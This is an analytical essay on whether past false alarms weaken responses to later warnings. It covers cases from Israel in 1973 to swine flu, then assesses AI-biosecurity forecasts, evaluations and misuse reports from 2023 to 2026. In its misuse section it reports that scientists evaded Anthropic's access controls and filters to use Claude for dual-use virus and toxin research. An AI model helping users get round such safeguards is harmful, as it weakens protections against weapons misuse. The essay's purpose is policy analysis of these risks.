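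Officials may also respond differently to good and bad news. In experiments on studies of development programmes, Vivalt and Coville (*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, 2023) found that policymakers, practitioners and researchers changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and paid little attention to confidence intervals. Nobody has tested whether officials would accept a reassuring test result for an AI model more readily than an alarming one.

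### Israel's mobilisation in May 1973

People who study surprise attacks have worried about crying wolf for decades. Intelligence agencies look for signs that an enemy is preparing for war, but an enemy can complete its preparations and then not attack. According to *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024), governments will ignore an agency's later warnings if it warns on weak signs, but if it waits for strong signs, it may warn too late, because commanders often issue the order to attack only a few hours ahead.

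The standard example is Israel in 1973. That spring, Egypt moved forces towards the Suez Canal, and Israel received reports that war was coming. David Elazar, the chief of staff, took the reports seriously, and Israel spent tens of millions of dollars calling up some reservists and making other preparations. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. No attack came, so Zeira seemed to have been right and Elazar too cautious.

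In the autumn, Egypt and Syria massed their forces again, and Zeira again thought war unlikely. Israel did not order a large call-up of reservists until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before the attack. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Most studies of households examine whether a false alarm lowers trust in the person who raised it. In Israel, the alarm in May also raised the standing of the official who had disagreed with it. There was little evidence that this official had been right. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt postponed an attack because Israel mobilised or never planned one for May.

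Zeira already thought war unlikely before the false alarm in May, so the alarm cannot have caused his disbelief in October. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and the official inquiry after the war put much of the blame on this theory. Egypt also encouraged complacency by repeatedly calling up its reservists and sending them home, so the October build-up looked like another exercise. The false alarm probably did its damage by making other leaders more willing to defer to Zeira and less willing to pay for a second mobilisation.

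### From Iraq to Ukraine

In 2002 and 2003 the US and British governments said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed the United Nations Security Council drawings of what he said were mobile laboratories for making biological agents. Investigators found no such weapons after the invasion. The claim about the laboratories had come mainly from an Iraqi defector, who had made it up. Powell had disclosed an unusual amount of intelligence, but nobody in the audience could question the defector.

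Eighteen years later, the same two governments warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. This warning was correct, which makes it the closest there is to a test of whether a false alarm weakens the response to a later, well-founded warning.

The fullest account is *THE PHONE CALL* (Taipei Times, 2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on interviews with more than 100 intelligence, military, diplomatic and political insiders. In mid-November 2021, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, told NATO countries' intelligence chiefs that there was a real chance of a massive invasion of Ukraine. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service supported her, but most of the others were sceptical.

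President Biden told officials to share as much intelligence with allies as they could and to make some of it public. Several agencies checked each release for anything that might expose a source. One European official recalled receiving classified briefings and then reading the same information in the New York Times a few hours later. But American officials often gave no indication of where the most sensitive intelligence came from. One European foreign minister remembered the message as "You have to take our word for it." Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, maintained that the United States had not held back anything that would have changed the allies' minds.

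Reporters made the same complaint as the minister. On 3 February 2022, State Department spokesperson Ned Price announced that Russia was considering a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invasion. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence. Price said he had "just delivered" it and offered a printout of the briefing, according to Axios' *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations* (2022). In the State Department's transcript (2022), Lee objected that an official's statement was not evidence, and said he remembered the claims about Iraqi weapons and the assurances that Kabul would not fall to the Taliban.

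In those two examples the government had overstated one danger and understated the other, so Lee was questioning whether official statements were reliable at all rather than accusing the government of habitual alarmism. He asked for evidence but said he was not claiming the allegation was false. NPR's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022) similarly reported the warning prominently while noting that Price had not set out the evidence for it.

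Price defended the secrecy as standard protection for sources and methods. He also argued that the announcement was meant to deter Russia, so the absence of a video would not prove there had been no plan. Lee replied that this made the claim "unprovable". Both had a point, and the colour-coded terrorism alerts had raised the same difficulty. Russia invaded three weeks later, which confirmed the main warning but did not settle whether anyone had planned the video.

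Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The U.S. warning of a fake Russian video isn’t Alex Jones territory* criticised Price for explaining the claim badly and for being hostile to the press, but judged the claim plausible because Russia had used fabricated evidence before. Readers could consider that record without seeing the intelligence. No comparable record exists for attacks in which AI helped someone make a biological weapon.

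### How much of the disbelief came from Iraq

Some participants blamed Iraq. The European foreign minister had believed the Americans in 2003 and reminded Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, of this. John Foreman, then Britain's defence attaché in Moscow, called allied reluctance "definitely a legacy of Iraq". These recollections come from interviews years later, when officials who had misjudged Russia had a reason to blame Washington's record rather than their own analysis.

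The Taipei Times and Gustafson and colleagues describe a more complicated pattern of doubt among governments than one would expect if distrust left over from Iraq had been the main cause. In that case, the doubters should have been the governments with the most reason to feel misled.

| Government | View of a full-scale invasion | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Expected it | Had seen most of the US intelligence and had its own |
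| Estonia | Judged Russia ready to attack from the second half of February | Its own assessment of the build-up |
| Poland | Doubted it until the last two weeks | Thought the Russian troops in Belarus too weak, then received new intelligence about them |
| France | Doubted it until at least the evening before | Thought the cost to Russia would be "monstrous" |
| Germany | Doubted it to the end | Thought Putin had not decided and that diplomacy might still work |
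| Ukraine | President Zelensky doubted it until the final days | Thought it irrational, and feared panic and economic damage |

Britain had made the same false claims about Iraq as the United States, yet it believed the warning about Ukraine, probably because its officials could see the evidence. Poland had sent troops to Iraq in 2003, but its former intelligence chief gave military reasons for doubting an invasion of Ukraine. France and Germany had opposed the Iraq war. No source establishes this, but being right in 2003 may have made them more confident in their scepticism, as Zeira's colleagues became after May 1973.

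The French ambassador in Kyiv recalled that France had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking. The Europeans thought Russia had far too few soldiers to hold Ukraine and assumed that Putin knew it. They were right about the soldiers but wrong to assume that Putin reasoned as they did, an error intelligence analysts call *mirror imaging*.

Ukraine provides the clearest evidence that Iraq was not the main reason the American warnings were doubted. In February its border guards intercepted a message in which a Chechen commander in Belarus said his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelensky heard the recording but was not convinced. Distrust of the Americans cannot explain why he doubted his own agency. He also had a political reason to play down the danger, because he feared that talk of war would wreck the economy and make people flee. The French and Germans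 were also telling him that the warnings were nonsense, which probably affected him much as neighbouring counties affected the American flood managers.

Some false alarms were more recent than Iraq. Russian troops had massed near Ukraine in April 2021, and Biden was worried enough to call Putin, but Russia soon announced that its exercises were over. In early 2022, US officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and Biden later told allies that it could come on 16 February. Bruno Kahl, the head of German foreign intelligence, said afterwards that the Americans and British had got the timing right after getting it wrong earlier. Gustafson and colleagues call this the "age-old problem" of crying wolf, but argue that an error of a few days mattered little. The missed dates in 2022 also cannot explain why NATO's intelligence chiefs were already sceptical in November 2021.

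Governments that disbelieved the warnings still took minor precautions. Many European countries reduced their embassies in Kyiv to a skeleton staff and drew up evacuation plans. A few Ukrainian military intelligence officers rented safe houses and withdrew large amounts of cash under cover of a training exercise. Martial law would have let the army reposition its troops, but it was far more disruptive, and Ukraine did not introduce it until the invasion had begun. The cost-loss rule predicts this pattern for people who think an event improbable but possible.

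The warning was also partly wrong, because the Americans and British expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Oleksiy Reznikov, Ukraine's defence minister, recalled that the Pentagon firmly refused his request for more and better weapons in November 2021. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. By his account, a source that exaggerates how hopeless a situation is can discourage even people who believe the source from helping.

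The intelligence failure over Iraq probably made some allies more likely to doubt the warning, but most of them had other reasons for doubt that would have been enough on their own. A source can also recover quickly after a correct warning. Gustafson and colleagues judge that the invasion at least partly restored the reputation of US and British intelligence. Bayes' rule would justify such a recovery, because sceptics had thought the invasion so unlikely.

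Gustafson and colleagues report that the United States later released some assessments in which it had only low or medium confidence. One official said the intelligence did not have to be solid because it was more important to get ahead of Putin. Gustafson and colleagues warn that such releases could damage the credibility the intelligence agencies had regained.

### Whether officials gave up on the subject after Iraq

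A failed warning might also discredit a whole subject. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that US policymakers moved on from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons after the Iraq war revealed none. They describe a repeating cycle in which leaders neglect these weapons, an attack surprises them, the military improvises a response, and a commission investigates why the country was unprepared. As government expertise shrinks, outsiders with frightening hypothetical scenarios take over the debate.

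Reorganisation and budget pressure explain the timing of the neglect better than disappointment over Iraq does. If Iraq had been the cause, the neglect should have begun soon after the 2003 invasion, but most of the changes that Arnold and Mauroni list came much later. Congress ended an annual report on countering the spread of such weapons in 2013, and the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019. The annual conferences they praise began in 2008 and faded after a different military command took over responsibility in 2018. An Air Force research centre closed in 2025 for budgetary reasons, and the Trump administration has recently cut or closed several other offices.

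Arnold and Mauroni report that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been largely flat for 20 years. Inflation reduces what a flat budget can buy, but officials would presumably have cut the budget itself if they had stopped believing in the threat. Congress also set up the Graham–Talent commission after the Iraq war and kept funding BioWatch through dozens of false alarms.

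The article cites no interviews, votes or internal documents in which policymakers gave Iraq as their reason for losing interest. Its authors have long experience in chemical and biological defence and want the government to rebuild expertise like theirs. That gives them a stake in the argument, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Critics object that imagined AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. If they are right, people are still listening to alarming scenarios, which points away from a cry-wolf effect. The danger is then that poorly supported warnings will take money and attention from existing threats. Officials could make that mistake even if they fully trusted every source.

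### Influenza in 1976 and 2009

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a strain of swine influenza that experts thought resembled the 1918 pandemic strain. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. The virus never spread widely beyond the base. In December the government suspended the campaign because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that can cause paralysis.

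When a new swine influenza virus appeared in April 2009, the US government bought vaccine for another national campaign despite memories of the 1976 swine flu vaccination fiasco. But 33 years had passed, and most of the officials were new.

Holmes (2009), writing for the public relations trade press in the second week of the 2009 flu outbreak, thought that reporters' memories of false alarms over SARS, avian influenza and the Y2K computer bug were making it very difficult to advise the public. In New Matilda's *The WHO That Cried Flu?* (2009), the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman conceded that health officials might find it harder to convince people next time. But Jody Lanard, his wife and colleague, cited hurricane studies in which people forgave a false alarm if they saw that their leaders cared about their welfare.

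Vasterman and colleagues analysed Dutch newspaper and television coverage of swine flu from April to December 2009. They found that it was intensive and alarming, especially in the first and third stages of the epidemic. The experts and officials whom journalists quoted were about as alarming as the journalists themselves. Reporters had apparently continued to pass on official warnings without toning them down, despite the earlier scares.

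Journalists also wrote about whether warnings of the 2009 swine flu outbreak should be believed. *Crying wolf?* (Nerlich and Koteyko, 2012) compared British newspaper articles and blogs from the start of the outbreak until the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. It found that earlier warnings about other epidemics had fed an argument over who was to blame for hype, and that some journalists blamed their own profession. This argument began before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be, so the new warning could not yet have failed. The study shows that journalists remembered past alarms, but not that they or their readers responded less to the new one.

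*Communicating uncertainty* (Fogarty, Holland and colleagues, 2011), a study of Australian television coverage, observes that officials risk accusations of scaremongering if they make strong statements about a new disease, and of complacency if they say too little.

The 2009 H1N1 flu turned out to be mild for most people, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. It also criticised the WHO for secrecy about possible conflicts of interest. The WHO had withheld the names of the experts on its emergency committee to protect them from outside pressure, and critics suspected that it was hiding links to vaccine manufacturers. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of improper commercial influence, but by then the suspicion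 had circulated for more than a year.

The charge of exaggeration was also only partly fair. The pandemic was much less deadly than many plans had assumed, but researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, far more than the roughly 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths.

Bangerter and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal investigation of public trust in institutions relative to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic in Switzerland*, questioned the same 602 members of the Swiss public in spring 2009 and again a year later. Their trust in almost every institution in the survey fell. The survey had no comparison group, and many people were worried about the vaccine's side effects, so it can't show how much of the fall came from a belief that officials had exaggerated. It also measured the public's trust, not that of the journalists and parliamentarians who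 made the accusations.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. It withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. The Guardian said in a headline that the system might be "too dangerous to release". Some researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton mocked the coverage in a blog post called *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. It released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

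OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 does not meet the definition of a false alarm, because the company said that misuse was possible without giving a date or probability, and called its caution an experiment. People now often cite GPT-2 as an example of AI companies crying wolf. They remember that OpenAI described the model as dangerous and that it then seemed harmless when anyone could use it.

Seven years later, some of the same people issued a similar warning. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to hack computer systems, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. As with GPT-2, people asked whether the company was exaggerating when it described its product as too powerful for general release.

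This time, outsiders could find much of the answer within months. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that Mythos Preview was also the first model to defeat a small, weakly defended test network at the institute.

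Specialists in another field then acted on the model's results. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. They could check the mathematics, so they did not need to trust Anthropic.

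People who could test a later warning took it seriously despite the earlier one about GPT-2. The GPT-2 warning's effect on everyone else is unknown. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. Roose was describing an impression rather than a measured change in trust, and few advocates had predicted that those systems would cause a catastrophe.

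The two episodes also differ in too many ways to compare cleanly. By 2026 AI was far more capable and familiar, and a computer break-in either works or fails, whereas the harm from machine-written text is spread thinly and hard to trace. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards may have contained the danger, but an onlooker might conclude from the quick release that it had never been real. Evaluators could partly test whether it was real by letting a model attack a simulated network, but they cannot run the equivalent test for biological weapons, which would mean letting a novice try to make and release a dangerous pathogen.

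## The record of AI-bio warnings since 2023 and how they were received

Nobody can safely test an AI-bio warning from start to finish, so people issuing these warnings have relied on forecasts, partial tests and what companies see their own users doing. The main warnings since 2023 fall into four kinds: dated forecasts, statements that a company cannot rule out a risk, test results, and reports of actual misuse.

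| Warning | Kind | What would have shown it false | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, July 2023: a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply all the missing knowledge for a biological attack | Dated forecast | Tests in mid-2026 in which models without safeguards still left large gaps | Unresolved |
| OpenAI, June 2025: its coming models will reach "High" biological capability | Forecast, loosely dated | A run of new models that OpenAI rated below High | Confirmed by OpenAI's own rating, but the ability itself is unresolved |
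| Anthropic, May 2025: it cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help novices | Risk not ruled out | Test scores clearly below the company's threshold | Unresolved |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026: AI makes novices far more accurate on computer-based biology tasks | Test result | Similar scores with and without AI | Confirmed for those tasks, not for laboratory work |
| Outside scientists, spring 2026: chatbots give dangerous biological advice | Test result | Answers that experts judged useless | Unresolved as a claim about real harm |
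| Anthropic, September 2026: scientists evaded its controls to use Claude for worrying research | Report of misuse | Account records that outsiders cannot see | Undisputed as to the evasion, unresolved as to any link with weapons |

None of these warnings is a false alarm in the strict sense, because none gave a time and place for an attack.

### Forecasts

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known warning with a timeframe to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his broad claim that people could soon misuse AI to "cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". In his more specific written testimony, he said Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying which steps towards a weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in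 textbooks. He said the AI tools of the time could supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that in two to three years there would be a "substantial risk" that AI tools would supply all of it, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. Anthropic published only a general description of the study.

The forecast period ended in July 2026, but the forecast is still hard to score. "Substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%. Amodei predicted an ability rather than an attack, so three years without an attack are very weak evidence against the forecast. The forecast also applied only if developers didn't add safeguards, and they did add them.

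In a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, about two years after the forecast, AI helped novices modestly at most. This is the best evidence from that time, and it counts against the strongest reading of the forecast. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of the models available a year later, and Anthropic now says its own tests no longer settle the matter. A critic can fairly say that two years was too soon, but not that the forecast as a whole has failed.

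In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology. Under the company's safety rules, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice recreate a known biological threat. The following month OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. The forecast soon proved correct, but OpenAI had also run the tests and decided the rating. It chose the rating as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had tightened its precautions, but not whether the danger had arrived.

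Some forecasts have also been too reassuring. Around the start of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and biosecurity experts when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Most thought this would happen after 2030. Follow-up work suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level in April 2025. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model could match the virologists on the test.

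*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar conditional forecast. If AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to produce a complex virus, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave similar median forecasts, though all were highly uncertain.

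A legislator can apply the cost-loss rule to numbers like these, which was not possible with Amodei's forecast. However, even a decade without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence against them.

### Risks that a company cannot rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's rules required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help. It said it applied the safeguards because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", a statement quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

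Anthropic published some of the evidence. In one trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The groups were small, outsiders could not see the plans or check the scoring, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

When a company says it cannot rule out a risk, it is describing its evidence, so the statement is false only if its tests did rule the risk out. The statement is therefore easy to defend, but readers learn little from it. Epoch AI examined the biological tests of eight AI developers and found that the published question sets had all quickly become *saturated*, meaning models scored too high for the questions to separate a worrying model from a harmless one. A company whose tests are saturated cannot rule out the risk even if the risk is small,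 and it will probably have to say the same about each later model until it has better tests.

Anthropic has defended precaution by citing a "combination of high consequences and increasing plausibility". Under the cost-loss rule, that combination is enough to justify an inexpensive filter, but it is not enough to justify an expensive law without an estimate of the probability.

A later Anthropic statement can make the company's May 2025 ASL-3 warning look like a false alarm. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The 2025 warning was about novices and known weapons, so the two statements are compatible. But the New York Times reporter Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*,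 didn't mention that the statement was about sophisticated users and reported that the older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research. A reader who remembered the 2025 headlines might well conclude that Anthropic had withdrawn its warning.

Anthropic added that it could not give the same assurance about its current models. Its warning had become more serious, because it now covered trained scientists as well as novices, but the company still described the risk as one it could not rule out. Readers who had stopped paying close attention could easily have missed the difference.

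### Test results

The first widely reported tests had no comparison group. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training got dangerous suggestions from chatbots within an hour, but nobody tested how far other students would get with a search engine. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist behind that exercise, also gave a demonstration to the White House that year. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says that Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help with a pathogen that could cause mass casualties, and a colleague then carried test tubes of unassembled components into a meeting on biological risks. The demonstration suggested that a chatbot could help an expert gather materials, but it did not test whether a novice could turn them into a weapon.

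Early studies that used comparison groups found little benefit from access to a language model. In January 2024 RAND, a research organisation, reported that teams with a language model had written attack plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. That same month, OpenAI gave tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

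In December 2024 Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues reviewed this literature in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They considered harm from language models that supply information and plans, and from specialised tools that help design biological agents. They judged most of the studies immature, speculative or not open enough about their methods. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, they concluded that the AI of the time did not "pose an immediate risk", partly based on safety tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. By April 2025, OpenAI had revised its assessment and thought its models were approaching the High level.

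The review does not conflict with OpenAI's later assessment, because Peppin and colleagues were writing about models from 2024 and earlier. But reassuring results go out of date as quickly as the models they describe. At a Federation of American Scientists expert meeting in Washington in June 2025, one participant observed that the research shaping policy that year had been published in 2024 and had used models from 2022. The participants warned against overconfidence in both directions, since impressive answers may not translate into ability in the laboratory and current obstacles may not last.

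A randomised laboratory trial published in early 2026 is the strongest evidence against the more alarming claims. Researchers assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about four people and five people). The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five separate tasks, but neither these differences nor the difference in completing the core sequence were statistically significant.

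Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but the effect could be anything from a small handicap to more than a doubling of the chance of success. So few people finished the full sequence that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate difference in completion rates.

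The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, were about four times as accurate with AI on computer-based tasks. The simplest explanation for the gap is that AI overcomes novices' difficulty in finding and applying written knowledge but not their lack of laboratory skill. To someone who knows both studies, a company that cites only the computer-based tasks will sound alarmist, and a critic who cites only the laboratory trial will sound complacent. Neither study tested trained biologists.

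In spring 2026, scientists who had tested chatbots gave the New York Times more than a dozen exchanges that they considered dangerous. One of them, David Relman, said a chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask, with a cunning he found "chilling". This time the AI companies were the sceptics. Alex Sanderford of Anthropic replied, as Futurism reported, that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. An OpenAI spokesperson said that this sort of expert testing did not show a meaningful increase in anyone's ability to cause harm.

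Sceptics make the same objection to the companies' own warnings. The companies may be right, since an expert's alarm at a transcript does not measure uplift. But the companies' reaction is hard to reconcile with the theory that they always exaggerate biological danger to advertise their products. A company might still welcome a warning it controls and resent one that makes a product already on sale look unsafe.

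### Viruses designed with AI

Peppin and colleagues considered one other route besides language models. In August 2026, news organisations reported that a Stanford team had used a different kind of AI to design new viruses and then grown them in the laboratory. The viruses infect and kill bacteria, which could make them useful as medicines. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, called it the first time anyone had used such technology to create an organism not found in nature.

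The result confirmed that AI can design a working virus, which had been uncertain, but it is weak evidence about terrorism. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* points out that the project still required a lot of manual laboratory work, and that a virus that attacks bacteria is many steps away from one that attacks people. The virus was also made by specialists, while most warnings are about novices. The team had released a manuscript nearly a year earlier, so the surge of concern in August followed the news coverage rather than a new discovery.

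Kaelber (2026), a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering, describes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* how fast such tools are improving. For one kind of protein design, about one attempt in a thousand worked in 2022. By 2025 about half did, so a small team could do what had once needed a large one. Kaelber thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in harmful ways, but cannot invent entirely new ones or remove the need for biological supplies. On this account, chatbot filters would do little to reduce the danger, because the most important design tools are not chatbots.

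### Reports of misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic published its first report describing suspected biological misuse by real users. Three of its five cases concerned viruses and two concerned venoms or toxins. The users had reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, and some had disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, and details of the biological agents and techniques. It described the users as working scientists and said it was not asserting that they had intended harm.

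Claude's contribution varied widely. In one of the virus cases, the filters confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help mainly clerical. In another, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, and the filters did not block it because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. The filters let most of the toxin work through because Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

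The company also gave a rough idea of how unusual such cases are, which most warnings don't do. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

None of the critics seems to dispute that scientists evaded Anthropic's controls to do research that could have harmful uses. Anthropic did not say that the research belonged to a weapons programme, though the two claims are easy to confuse. It wrote that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of sustained efforts by researchers linked to states of concern to use its models.

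Two outside experts read the report before publication, according to Volz. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, went further than the company and spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, said the findings gave real-world support to concerns about covert use of AI. Volz does not say that either expert saw the account records behind the report, so their endorsement is weaker than that of an evaluator who has inspected those records.

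Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All the pathogens circulate naturally somewhere, and armies study diseases to protect their own troops. Users who hide their location may want to conceal a weapons programme, or may want the best tool available for their careers. Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations and their funding to judge. Anthropic withheld those details, partly to protect scientists who might be innocent. The second claim will therefore probably stay unresolved unless a government investigates and publishes what it finds.

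Some newspapers dropped Anthropic's caveats. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the company's models to develop biological weapons. If investigators clear the scientists, readers of that article may wrongly remember Anthropic as having raised a false alarm. Headlines similarly presented the 2008 commission's conditional forecast as an unconditional prediction.

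### The case against the warnings

Most critics of AI-bio warnings argue that the danger is implausible or that the companies stand to gain from warning about it. Few make the literal cry-wolf charge that earlier warnings proved false and later ones therefore deserve less belief.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley comes closest to accusing people who warn about AI and biological weapons of crying wolf. Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new technology after another, including DNA synthesis, gene editing and now AI, would let untrained groups make biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such predictions confuse written instructions with the tacit knowledge that individuals and teams build through practice. A Soviet factory in Kazakhstan had detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon, yet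 it took five years to produce the weapon and needed on-site help from the scientists who had designed it.

Unlike a written protocol, an AI system can answer questions as problems arise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice would not notice when the answers were wrong, and the laboratory trial is consistent with this. Her argument is less reassuring about people who already have training and colleagues, such as the scientists in Anthropic's cases. The earlier predictions also came largely from other people, so the failure of those predictions is evidence against a style of reasoning more than against any particular AI company.

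In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni concedes that an AI model without safeguards might help with the middle stages of making a weapon. But Mauroni thinks the hardest parts are obtaining a suitable strain at the start and spreading it effectively at the end, and that articles about AI-assisted terrorism always leave these out. Mauroni adds that there is no one named in these articles who would attempt such an attack, given that states with biological weapons programmes can use older agents and a lone attacker can buy a gun.

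It is worth asking who would carry out an attack, because an ability that nobody wants to use causes no deaths. But the answer may not be known in advance. Investigators concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a US government scientist, whom nobody had named beforehand as a threat. Mauroni sets that case aside because the scientist was an expert, but the warnings of 2026 are increasingly about experts.

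In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) quotes several biologists who thought Anthropic had overreacted to its five cases. The virologist Kristian Andersen called many of the examples "just basic research" with frightening names, and objected to a company deciding alone which research is too dangerous to continue. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged the net effect of chatbots on biological risk to be "modest" for now. The virologist Angela Rasmussen accused "AI people" of promoting imaginary weapons to divert attention from the safety of their own products, and called this "an attempt at evading regulation".

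Another criticism is that the warnings are marketing. Honigsbaum reports that sceptics think companies advertise the dangers of AI to justify huge investments before they sell shares to the public. According to Rasmussen, they do it to escape regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would suit it.

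Some of these accusations may be true, but they can't all describe the same plan. Amodei publicly called for government regulation in the same week as the dispute over the five cases, which is hard to reconcile with Rasmussen's version and fits Sacks's better. Anthropic has also restricted a wide range of legitimate biology questions on its recent models and lost some customers as a result.

*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, an essay about AI warnings in general, argues that companies control the evidence, timing and interpretation of their warnings, so the public cannot tell science from branding and eventually goes numb. This argument does not depend on the companies' motives, and the essay grants that some warnings may be true. It proposes a group of public institutions that could test a company's claim within days or weeks of the announcement. The proposal suits claims about hacking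 better than claims about biology, where a realistic laboratory study takes months. The essay offers no measurements of the numbness it describes.

### The case against complacency

People who defend the warnings mostly argue that waiting for proof is a mistake, not that AI has already made biological attacks easy. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". The most convincing evidence for an AI-bio warning would be an attack, so a government that waits for that evidence will act too late to prevent it.

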